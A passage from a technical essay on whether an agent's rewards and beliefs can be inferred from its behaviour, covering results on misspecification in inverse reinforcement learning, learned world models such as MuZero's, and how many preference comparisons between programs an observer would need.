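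The formula of Cao and colleagues yields a reward for any dynamics T, however implausible. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's beliefs can therefore pick any dynamics and find a reward that fits the policy perfectly.

### What a wrong model of the agent can cost

Most observers assume that the agent's beliefs match the true dynamics, or the observer's own estimate of them. Even a slight error in this assumption can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

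In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how large that error can be. To compare two rewards, they first remove the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. They replace each reward with the smallest one that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can produce from it, then scale the result to length 1. Half the distance between the two resulting rewards ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the original rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for almost any two rewards picked at random.

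Their theorem applies to any rule under which S′-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, which includes all the standard ones. If the observer's dynamics differ from the agent's at all, the observer cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, so in the worst case it does no better than picking a reward at random.

To illustrate this, Skalse and Abate use a grid whose edges wrap around. The agent believes that the floor is slippery, so that trying to move right takes it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The observer believes that moves always go where the agent intends. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any rightward move, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any leftward move. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying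 to go left, so the agent behaves identically under both. Without slipping, going right is better under the first reward and going left is better under the second. These numbers are one choice that produces the effect.

A much smaller disagreement about the dynamics can do the same damage, but only with a more unusual reward. Suppose the robot that finds the left door open six times in ten gets a reward of 40.6 for an open door and −59.4 for a locked one. The average is still 0.6. If the chance of an open door is 59 per cent instead of 60, the average falls to −0.4. This one-point change makes the corridor bad instead of good, but only because the average of 0.6 is the difference between two much larger amounts. An error half that size would need amounts about twice as large to produce the same change.

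This suggests ruling out extreme rewards in advance. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible rewards may remove some of their negative results, as long as the true reward remains in the set. The most common restriction, which lets the reward depend only on the state and the action, is not enough by itself. It prevents S′-redistribution alone from changing the reward, but potential shaping then uses the average of Φ over the next states. That average depends on the dynamics, so the observer's error can still affect the inferred reward.

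Skalse and Abate prove a parallel theorem for the discount factor, and the robot at the lift illustrates it. With Φ set to 20 in the post room, a planner with a discount factor of 0.95 reversed the robot's choice. With Φ set to 100, a discount factor of 0.91 is enough to reverse it, and larger values of Φ bring the threshold arbitrarily close to 0.9.

An observer who had the agent's states and beliefs exactly right could still infer a badly wrong reward because of the discount factor, which is neither a state nor a belief about the world. The premise therefore leaves out at least one cause of error. Errors in estimating the policy are another cause. If any reward is made tiny, an agent with that reward and an agent with its negative both act almost at random, so their policies are nearly identical although their goals are opposite. Requiring large rewards doesn't help, because adding the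 same large shaping term to both makes them large without changing the behaviour.

Some errors in the rule matter much less. Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality but has the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly. The observer also finds the right optimal policies for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often, whatever the exact probabilities. These guarantees don't hold for an observer who assumes perfect optimality.

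### Whether small errors are likely to do harm

These theorems concern the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to prove them. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how error in the inferred reward depends on error in the model of the person, and their results were more hopeful.

Hong and colleagues first construct a worst case. For any decision process with continuous actions and any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the observer's model and for whom each recorded action is the most likely one. Even so, the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The person behaves oddly at the recorded actions and nowhere else. In their example, the person is very strongly drawn to a tiny interval around the one recorded action,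 but only if the reward parameter θ is below 0.001. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist, which seems right, since constructing one requires knowing the data in advance.

Their positive theorem rules this out with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, the logarithm of the probability of each action, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

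expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's predictions are from the person's behaviour, averaged over the states the person visits. If the person's only fault is a false belief about the dynamics, then

D ≤ 2·|A|·R·Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the probabilities the person believes and those the observer assumes.

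The error in the reward therefore shrinks in step with the error in the beliefs, but the guarantee can be weak. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a Δ of only 0.01 allows D to be as high as 8. A model has a divergence of 8 if it gives a probability of about 1 in 3,000 to an action the person always takes.

The results of their experiments were better than the bound guarantees. In three grids, a simulated person could walk past lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and the observer had to infer the value of the goal. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time, which the person underestimated. As the person's belief got worse, the error in the inferred reward grew, but less than proportionally to the divergence. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, where the observer had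 to infer the pad's location.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They trained a network to imitate these players and gave the observer a series of models, from a nearly optimal player to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurate the inferred reward. In their longer survey, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which, similarly, wrong models of behaviour led to large errors and better models reduced them.

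The two sets of results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. In each of these experiments by Hong and colleagues, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the value of the goal, so it could not vary by potential shaping. They also assume that only one reward fits the data best, because they treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Strong log-concavity has the same effect, because if two sets of parameters produced the same policy, the curve between them could not bend downwards all the way. Skalse and Abate object that the reward is not unique in most real cases, and that two rewards can be close in squared distance while ranking policies in opposite orders.

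An observer who already knows the form of the reward, and only needs to estimate one or two parameters, can therefore tolerate a slightly wrong account of the agent's beliefs. An observer may have this knowledge when watching a person play a game with known rules, but is much less likely to have it when studying a trained network, because the form of the reward is part of what the observer wants to find out.

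### Estimating the reward and the beliefs together

Another response is to infer the agent's beliefs and its reward from the same behaviour. The fearful and fragile robots show that this can't work without extra information, so these methods differ mainly in which information they add.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set up the general problem with three sets of parameters: one for the agent's reward, one for the dynamics the agent believes in and one for the real dynamics. The agent's actions depend on the first two, and what happens after each action depends on the third. The algorithm looks for the parameters that make the whole record most likely:

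Σ [log π(a|s) + log P(s′|s, a)],

where the sum runs over all recorded steps, π is the policy that follows from the reward and the believed dynamics, and P is the real dynamics. It starts from a guess, works out the policy, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the total, adjusts them all, and repeats.

In their experiment, though, Herman and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, which merges the second and third sets. The agent's choices are then evidence about the world. If an experienced walker avoids the forest, we can infer that it is probably hard to cross, even if the record contains few attempts.

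The test used a satellite image divided into squares. On open ground, a simulated agent moved as intended with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. In the forest, it moved as intended with probability 0.3. The algorithm assumed that each move works the same way in all squares with the same kind of ground. That left nine sets of probabilities to learn (four directions on two kinds of ground, plus staying put), with five possible results each, or 45 parameters.

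The method predicted the agent's behaviour better than two earlier methods and needed fewer demonstrations. It also did better when Herman and colleagues transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second image. The simulated agent knew the true dynamics, so the experiment shows that correct beliefs are a useful source of information but doesn't test whether the method can detect false ones. If we applied the method to the robot on the wet floor, we would conclude that the robot is fragile, because the logs show a 10 per cent chance of a slip.

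Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, allow the beliefs to be false and add a different kind of information, a set of training tasks whose reward the observer already knows. Suppose that on one such task slipping has a reward of −4, and the robot's choices imply that it values the risk of slipping at −2. It must then believe that it slips half the time. The observer can carry this belief over to a task with an unknown reward and conclude that the robot is fearful.

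Their algorithm, *inverse soft Q-learning*, links the agent's beliefs to its behaviour through Q(s, a), the long-run value of each action. It requires that actions with a higher Q be more likely, following a Boltzmann distribution, and that Q equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the next states the agent expects. The algorithm searches for values of Q and beliefs that make the recorded actions likely, and penalizes violations of the second requirement. Each task has its own Q, but all tasks must share the same beliefs.

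One task is not enough to infer the agent's beliefs, even when the reward is known, because the behaviour could fit a belief that every action leads straight to the goal. With several goals, that belief would require the same action to lead to different places. Reddy and colleagues also try a prior that limits the agent's expectations to places it could reach in one step. The prior helped when the agent's mistakes followed the same pattern everywhere, but had mixed effects when they varied from place to place.

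One test used a grid of 49 squares, each of which could be the goal, with 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. The simulated agent was wrong about what its controls did, so it might press "left" and move down. A standard method failed to learn the agent's reward when it assumed the agent's beliefs were correct, but learned it accurately once inverse soft Q-learning had recovered those beliefs. A variant of the approach by Herman and colleagues, which estimated rewards and false beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than recovering the beliefs first. In another simulation, the agent believed that objects stop moving as soon as nobody pushes them, and the algorithm recovered that belief.

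Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander with nine different landing sites. The algorithm tried 100 random settings of the game's physics and inferred that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A computer assistant used this result to guess where each player was trying to go, and steered there using the game's real physics. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

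This is good evidence that the assistant was useful, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might help players whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues point out that someone may know the true dynamics but be unable to plan with them in time. Such a player would produce the same data without having a false belief to correct. The experiment also didn't infer anyone's reward, since the observer knew the goal of every game.

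An observer can easily set a known reward for a person by telling them where to land, because they will usually try to land there. With an AI system, the observer would have to be sure that the system had adopted the goal it was given, which is close to what reward inference is supposed to establish. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but that it then usually becomes too difficult to learn the correct beliefs.

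Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, study people who rate a robot's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. Someone may give a plan a low rating because they dislike its result, or because they wrongly expect the robot to fail. The method uses these ratings to estimate a joint probability distribution over the person's reward and their beliefs about the robot. It approximates this distribution with variational inference because the exact calculation is too complex. In tests in simulation and with people whom the robot's appearance had misled about its abilities, the method recovered the true preferences, while earlier approaches could get them completely wrong. When several pairs of reward and beliefs explain the ratings equally well, the prior still determines which pair the method favours.

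In 2023, Wei and colleagues made that prior explicit. Their Bayesian method also estimates the agent's reward and its subjective dynamics together, and the observer sets in advance how accurate the agent's model is likely to be. They found that a strong prior in favour of accuracy led to policies that performed robustly in simulated robot-control tasks. Good performance doesn't establish that the inferred reward is the expert's own. If the agent's beliefs are false, a strong prior leads the observer to mistake their effects for part of the reward, and so to conclude again that the fearful robot is fragile.

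Ordinary feedback seems to have the same problem. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, show that people's feedback can reflect what they believe about the dynamics as well as what they want. If those beliefs are wrong, standard methods can infer a preference from the error. A system trained on the resulting reward would then act on that supposed preference, even if its own model of the world were correct.

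## When the agent's states are themselves learned

Even an observer who shares the agent's list of states can mistake a false belief for a preference. A system that has learned its world model may not share a list of states with anyone. The fourth premise of the argument for rescuing reward inference was that an observer can find out such a system's preferences over programs. To do so, the observer needs tests that match the distinctions the system makes, and training does not favor the distinctions an observer would choose.

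### What a learned world model contains

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a world model as an internal model of the *latent state* (the situation behind what the agent observes), how that state produces observations, and how actions change it. In current systems, the latent state is usually a long list of unlabeled numbers that a neural network computes from the observations so far.

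An agent uses such a model by trying out several actions in it. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) compares models that return a predicted reward for a sequence of actions, a predicted latent state, or a description in ordinary language. Only the descriptions contain statements that an observer can use directly as tests, and the internal state behind them may take a different form.

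*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a world model also only needs to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. Those properties can be few. MuZero, introduced by DeepMind in 2019, reached top-level play in chess, Go and Atari games. During training, its model steps through a recorded stretch of play, and at each step training corrects its predictions of the reward, the long-run value and the best move. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the model's transitions have no training target of their own. A latent state that loses track of half the pieces is good enough if the model can still predict the right reward, value and move from it.

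The *value equivalence principle* makes this precise. For a policy π and a function V that gives the value of each state, looking one step ahead from state s gives

Σ π(a|s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a)·V(s′)],

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Two sets of dynamics are value-equivalent, for a given collection of policies and value functions, if they give the same result in every state. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets a variant of MuZero's training objective in these terms.

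Suppose a robot's action always takes it to room B, which is worth 5. A model that predicts room A, worth 0, or room C, worth 10, with equal probability also gives an expected value of 5, so it fits as well as the true model when training uses value alone. But if room C's value later falls to 2, this model gives 1, while the correct value is still 5.

In this case, reading the network's internal probabilities does not separate the agent's beliefs from its utilities. The network assigns a 50 per cent chance to room C, but that number is a by-product of the values it was learning to predict, so a planner that combined it with a different utility would get wrong answers.

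*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model evaluates unseen policies poorly. The system still plays well, partly because its search favours moves for which the model is more accurate. But programs often describe plans that the agent would never carry out, and a model like this is least reliable for those plans.

### How coherent the learned states are

MuZero plans with its model, but many other networks only learn to predict what comes next in a sequence, and researchers disagree about whether they learn anything like a set of states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using the Myhill-Nerode theorem. If a system has finitely many states and no redundant ones, then for any two states, some sequence of steps is possible from one but not the other. Two histories that lead to the same state must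 allow the same continuations.

The researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A state here is the current intersection together with the destination. In one test, they gave a network two routes to the same state and checked whether it accepted the same continuations after both. In another, they gave it routes to different states and checked whether it found the continuations that are valid from one state but not the other. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the current intersection from the network's internal activity.

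| Training routes | Valid next turns | Intersection found by probe | Same state recognized (precision) | Different states told apart (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three networks did well on the usual measures of how well they had learned Manhattan's streets, but on stricter tests none could reliably identify when two routes had reached the same place. This weakness had practical effects for the network trained on shortest paths, which gave valid directions for 99 per cent of trips, but only 69 per cent when the experimenters replaced one turn in a hundred with a random detour. The network trained on random walks stayed at 99 per cent with the same detours.

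Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined how networks extend what they have learned to new tasks. They randomly labelled each state in a proposed list 0 or 1, trained a copy of the network on a few labelled examples, and looked at the labels it gave to other inputs. They repeated this with many sets of labels. If the network groups situations as the list does, it should give the same label to inputs from the same state and often give different labels to inputs from different states.

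Networks that had learned Othello tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same legal moves. When retrained to output the whole board, they often got it wrong but produced a board with the right legal moves. A network trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, yet did not group situations by the masses, positions and velocities that determine the motion. Vafa and colleagues retrained it to predict the strength of gravity, then searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and did not include distance.

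These were fairly small networks, trained for the experiments. The 2024 paper also tested the large language models of its time on seating puzzles and found similar results. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 for recognizing that two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements. These results don't show how coherent the much stronger models of 2026 are.

The kind of incoherence a system has matters for the program theorem. If a system treats two routes to the same corner differently, an observer can describe this by adding tests about the route, though this takes many more atoms. If it groups situations differently for different tasks, as the orbit network seems to, one set of atoms may not fit its preferences across tasks, and those preferences may violate cancellation. The labelling method could help an observer check whether a proposed list of tests matches the system's own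 distinctions, but it can't produce the list, because the experimenters need to know the states before they can assign the labels.

### Two ways to build states from tests

Telling states apart by what can happen next also gives a way to build them. In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh define a test as a sequence of actions and observations, such as "push the left door and see it open". The test's *prediction* is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions, given everything that has happened so far. A *predictive state representation* is a short list of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate those of every other test. The state is then the list of these tests' current predictions.

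Suppose that the cleaners in the delivery robot's building have become careless. The corridor lights are on 90 per cent of the time when the left door is unlocked and 20 per cent of the time when it is locked. Let x be the prediction for "push the left door and see it open". The prediction for "look up and see the lights on" is

0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.7x.

If x is 0.6, the robot sees the lights on with probability 0.62. If it sees them on, x rises to 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.62, or about 0.87. Here x serves as the state, and we can describe it without mentioning a lock. Littman, Sutton and Singh proved that if a model with k hidden states generates the observations, k tests are always enough.

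The atoms of constructive decision theory are also built from tests, but the two kinds of test have little in common besides the name.

| | Predictive state representation | Constructive decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| A test | a sequence of actions and observations | a statement that is true or false |
| A state | a list of probabilities | a list of truth values |
| What the observer supplies | the possible actions and observations | the primitive tests and primitive choices |
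| The data | how often each observation follows each action | preferences between programs |
| When two situations count as the same | every sequence of actions has the same prospects | every primitive test has the same truth value |

Littman, Sutton and Singh's approach requires less of the observer, who doesn't have to think of locks or lights. But states that the observer builds from recorded data describe the building, not how the robot sees it. To learn how the robot sees it, the observer needs the robot's own predictions. A network that generates video of its predicted observations could supply them, but MuZero predicts only rewards, values and moves. If an agent makes such predictions and acts on them, they reveal its beliefs without involving its utilities, which preferences over programs can't do.

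A predictive state representation leaves out anything that no future observation will reveal. Suppose the robot has dropped a parcel down a chute and will never learn whether it broke. The robot's predictions about future observations are the same in both cases, so the representation treats the two cases as one state. A program can still depend on the statement "the parcel broke", and the robot may care whether that statement is true.

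An observer could combine the approaches by turning a prediction into a condition, as in "if pushing the left door would open it then go left else go right". The observer can then generate tests mechanically instead of having to notice what matters. With ten actions and ten observations, there are 100 one-step tests and 10,000 two-step tests. But somebody still has to decide which camera images count as the same observation.

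### Recovering the dynamics from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) takes the states as given. It proves that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment's dynamics, and that an observer can work out this model from the agent's choices. The proof applies to environments with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and dynamics that stay the same over time. It also requires that the agent sees the current state and never acts at random.

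The agent receives its goal as an instruction. A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose length is its *depth*, and the agent can also receive a choice between sequences. Let n be the greatest depth and δ the *failure rate*, which means that the agent's chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If P is the true probability of some transition, the observer can estimate it with an error of at most

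√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method resembles a series of bets. Suppose the robot that can cross a wet floor is told to cross it 100 times. If it first switches on its lamp, it must slip at most k times to succeed. If it first sounds its horn, it must slip more than k times. If the chance of a slip is 10 per cent on each crossing, the probability of at most 9 slips is 0.45 and the probability of at most 10 is 0.58. A competent robot therefore sounds the horn for k = 9 and switches on the lamp for k = 10, and the observer estimates the chance of a slip at 10 in 100. This goal has a depth of 201, two steps for each crossing plus the first action. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, the bound on the error is about 3 percentage points.

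In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not reveal anything about the dynamics. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, and to agents that act at random if their failure rate is below one half.

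Richens and colleagues present their theorem as completing a set of three methods. Planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a model, and their method infers the model from behaviour and a goal. Because their method needs the goal, it doesn't supply beliefs independently of utilities. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, makes the same point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, in which the observer changes the environment instead of the goal.

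The theorem also concerns the true dynamics, so it can't reveal a false belief. A fearful robot that expects to slip half the time would sound the horn for every k up to 49 and nearly always fail for k = 30, which makes it too incompetent for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues mention a variant that fits this case better. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same algorithm returns that model. The fearful robot would change its answer at k = 50, while a fragile robot, which has correct beliefs but suffers more from each slip, would change at k = 10. No record of their ordinary choices between the wet floor and the long way round could distinguish them.

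This works only if the robot adopts the goal it is given, and if success is worth the same to it after few slips as after many. Savage made the same assumption about prizes, but repetition makes it matter much less here. Suppose success after few slips is worth 21 times as much to the robot as success after many. It will then switch on the lamp once the probability of at most k slips exceeds 1/22, which happens at k = 5, so the observer estimates 5 per cent instead of 10. With 10,000 crossings, the robot would switch on the lamp at about k = 950, and the estimate would be 9.5 per cent. The difficulty remains for one-off facts, such as whether the door is locked today.

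Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent does well on every goal, and they check an agent's competence one transition at a time. Where the agent does well, they get a tighter bound, 0.67 percentage points instead of 5.31 in one example with a key and a door. Where it does badly, they prove that one can construct false dynamics that make its behaviour look competent. The observer needs the transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, to tell which case applies. An observer can therefore use the method to confirm that an agent has learned something true, but not to find out what a mistaken agent believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive limits on how well an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour, even assuming that a world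 model guides the agent.

All of these methods describe goals and transitions in terms of states the observer already has. Levine asks whose variables a recovered model uses, and whether an "alien mind" might divide the world into concepts that we can't express in our own. John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of *natural latents* offers one answer. It gives conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have hidden variables that translate into each other. We don't yet know how often trained networks meet such conditions.

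Richens and colleagues discuss Halpern and Piermont's theorem about programs only to contrast it with their own. They object that representation theorems can fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and has not learned anything. Neither Blume and colleagues nor *Subjective Causality* applies its theorem to inverse reinforcement learning. The idea that preferences over programs could supply the missing states is an inference from two separate literatures, and neither has tested it.

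### A fruit picker that has never seen red unripe fruit

Suppose engineers trained a fruit-picking machine in an orchard where fruit was red exactly when it was ripe. An observer writes programs with two primitive tests, "the fruit is red" and "the fruit is ripe", and two primitive choices, picking the fruit and leaving it. The machine prefers to pick red ripe fruit and leave green unripe fruit. It is indifferent to what a program does with red unripe fruit or green ripe fruit, so both of these atoms are null.

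The theorem gives a number for picking in each atom, relative to leaving. Suppose the picker believes that half of all fruit is red and ripe and the other half green and unripe. Two different utilities fit equally well:

| Atom | Number from the theorem | Probability | Utility if it wants ripe fruit | Utility if it wants red fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, ripe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Red, unripe | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
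| Green, ripe | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Green, unripe | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

In each row, multiplying the probability by either utility gives the number from the theorem. As long as the picker only works in the old orchard, it doesn't matter which utility is right. Suppose the owner then plants a variety that turns red early, so that out of 1,000 fruits, 400 are red and ripe, 300 are red and unripe, and 300 are green and unripe. A planner that uses the last column picks all 700 red fruits. If the picker wants ripe fruit, this is worth 400 − 300 = 100 to it, while picking only the ripe fruit would be worth 400. To avoid this mistake, the observer needs the utility in the red and unripe atom, which the picker's preferences don't determine.

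Further comparisons between programs can't help, because the picker is indifferent whenever two programs differ only in the null atoms. If an agent believes red unripe fruit doesn't exist, the observer could ask what it would prefer if some did. But the picker's world model may sort fruit by colour alone, since merging "red" and "ripe" didn't hurt its performance in training. In that case, both tests are true in the same states, and its theory contains "the fruit is ripe if and only if it is red". None of its states represents a red unripe fruit, so there may be no fact yet about what it wants when a fruit is red but unripe.

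The observer could use the labelling method of Vafa and colleagues, training copies of the picker's network on a few fruits with random labels and then showing them a red unripe fruit. If the copies always give it the same label as a red ripe one, the network probably merges the two. The observer would learn something about the picker's states, but nothing about its utility.

The observer can't rely on the engineers' training reward either. Levine notes that an agent trained to maximize a reward often doesn't adopt it as its own goal, especially when its later environment differs from the training environment. In the old orchard, the agent would have received a reward for ripe fruit on exactly the same occasions as a reward for red fruit.

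### When the vocabulary changes

Suppose the engineers now fit the picker with a sensor for softness and continue its training until it can tell ripe fruit from unripe. The picker has then gained a test, and Blume and colleagues leave this kind of learning to future work.

Before the change, "the fruit is red" was the only test, and picking red fruit had the number 0.5. Afterwards, the atom "red" splits into "red and ripe" and "red and unripe". An old program does the same thing in both parts, so if the picker's preferences between old programs stay the same, the theorem implies that the numbers for the two parts add up to 0.5. Those preferences don't determine the individual numbers, which could be 0.5 and 0, 0.8 and −0.3, or −0.2 and 0.7.

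In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for the beliefs in *"Reverse Bayesianism": A Choice-Based Theory of Growing Awareness*. When an agent discovers possibilities it had not conceived of, it moves some probability from the old states to the new ones, but the old states keep their proportions. If the picker gave red ripe fruit 0.6 and green unripe fruit 0.4, and now gives red unripe fruit 0.1, the old probabilities become 0.54 and 0.36, which are still in a ratio of 3 to 2. Karni and Vierø derive this rule from axioms that link the agent's preferences before and after the discovery, so an observer could check whether a system follows it. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new state gets or how much the agent values a consequence it has just discovered. It also describes an agent that revises its beliefs in an orderly way, but further training can change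 anything in a network.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent that has a utility function over the states of its model and then replaces that model with a better one. The agent's goal may then no longer be well defined. De Blanc looks for a probabilistic map between the new states and the old ones that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. Each new state then gets the average utility of the old states it corresponds to.

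For the picker, the result depends on what its old model could predict. If that model predicted only colours, a red unripe fruit behaves just like the old state "red" and gets the same utility, so the picker keeps picking sour fruit. If the old model also predicted that red fruit tastes sweet, a red unripe fruit matches neither old state well. The map might treat it as half "red" and half "green", which have utilities of 1 and −1, and give it a utility of 0. The procedure doesn't take into account why anyone wanted the fruit picked. It extends the old utility function sensibly, but not necessarily in the way that the picker will adopt or that its owner would want.

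### Looking for tests inside the network

If an observer can't guess which tests matter to a system, researchers might be able to find them in the network using interpretability methods. Richens and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Researchers can choose the features in advance and train probes to detect them, but this can only confirm features they have already thought of. They can also use unsupervised methods, such as *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activity down into a large set of features that are rarely active together. These methods can find features that the researchers hadn't thought of, such as the corridor lights that the delivery robot used.

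Finding a feature doesn't establish that the system uses it. In the Manhattan experiment, the probe identified the right intersection in 91 per cent of cases, even though the network hardly ever treated two routes to the same state alike. Researchers therefore also change a feature inside the network and check whether the behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that using this method to prove a world model can be circular, since behaving well under such changes nearly amounts to having a causal model already. The circularity matters less to an observer looking for tests, because a feature that changes the agent's choices is worth asking about anyway.

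An observer still has to put each feature into words, because a test is a statement. The agent must understand the statement when it appears in a program, and the statement must describe the same situations that the feature responds to. If a feature of the picker's network were labelled "ripe fruit", the label would pass every check in the old orchard, even if the feature responded only to colour. Pictures of fruit from elsewhere would expose the mistake if they included unripe red fruit. The observer would then know that the picker's preferences about "ripe" fruit were really about red fruit, but not what the picker would want if it could distinguish ripeness from colour.

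## The comparisons the theorem needs, and what language models supply

An observer who has found tests that match an agent's own distinctions still needs the agent's preferences between programs. Records of behaviour contain few of these preferences, because they show the policy the agent followed but not the policies it could have followed instead.

### What a demonstration leaves out

Suppose the robot that ranks its four programs in the order a, c, d, b always follows a, which goes right whether or not the door is locked. An observer who assumes that the robot picked the best of the four can infer that it prefers the right corridor in both cases. But a robot with the order a, d, c, b would behave the same way, so the observer can't tell in which case going right matters more. If the robot sometimes made mistakes, the observer could learn this from how often it made each one, but only with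 the right rule for linking reward to behaviour.

The observer also has to guess which options the chooser considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only bag they noticed. An observer who assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger bag will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

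Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who chose the best route across a grid with patches of lava from a limited set of routes. A robot assumed a different set, inferred the person's reward and planned its own route. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's actual set. The median loss was zero, and the average was close to zero when both sets included the best route overall. When only the robot's set included that route, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot's set also contained all of the person's routes, and 2.06 if it didn't. The largest loss was 24.7.

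The worst losses occurred when the person's choice was the worst route on the robot's list. Suppose a person can choose only between two long routes through lava and takes the slightly better one. If the robot's list contains that route and several shorter, safer ones, the robot will infer that the person prefers long routes through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. With a trained network, it isn't clear what the options were, because policies that training never reached don't count as rejected options.

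A comparison between two programs avoids this guesswork, because the question states both options.

### Counting the comparisons

With n primitive tests and m primitive choices, there are m^(2ⁿ) programs that behave differently. Since the zero of the utility scale is arbitrary in each atom, only 2ⁿ(m − 1) utility differences matter. With three choices, the counts are:

| Tests | Atoms | Different programs | Pairs of programs | Utility differences |
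|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 36 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 81 | 3,240 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 | 21,520,080 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 43,046,721 | about 9 × 10¹⁴ | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 4 × 10⁴⁸⁸ | about 7 × 10⁹⁷⁶ | 2,048 |

With three tests, an observer could ask 21.5 million questions to learn 16 numbers. The unit is also arbitrary, so there are only 15 ratios to find. Without lotteries, even all the answers might not determine these ratios. If the agent strictly prefers one program in every pair, a small enough change to any of the 16 numbers leaves every preference the same, so a range of values fits the answers.

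Lotteries with known odds let an observer measure how strongly an agent prefers one program to another, as well as which it prefers. Let w be the program that makes the agent's least preferred choice in every atom. Let x be w with the single change that the agent values most, and let y be w with some other single change. The observer looks for the probability r at which the agent is indifferent between y and a lottery that gives x with probability r and w otherwise. Then r is the value of the change in y as a fraction of the value of the change in x.

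Each answer to a question about r halves the range of values r could have, so seven answers determine r to within one percentage point. Fifteen ratios therefore take 105 questions. Finding the worst choice in each of the eight atoms takes another 16, and finding the most valuable change takes 15. The total is 136 if the agent satisfies the axioms and never answers carelessly.

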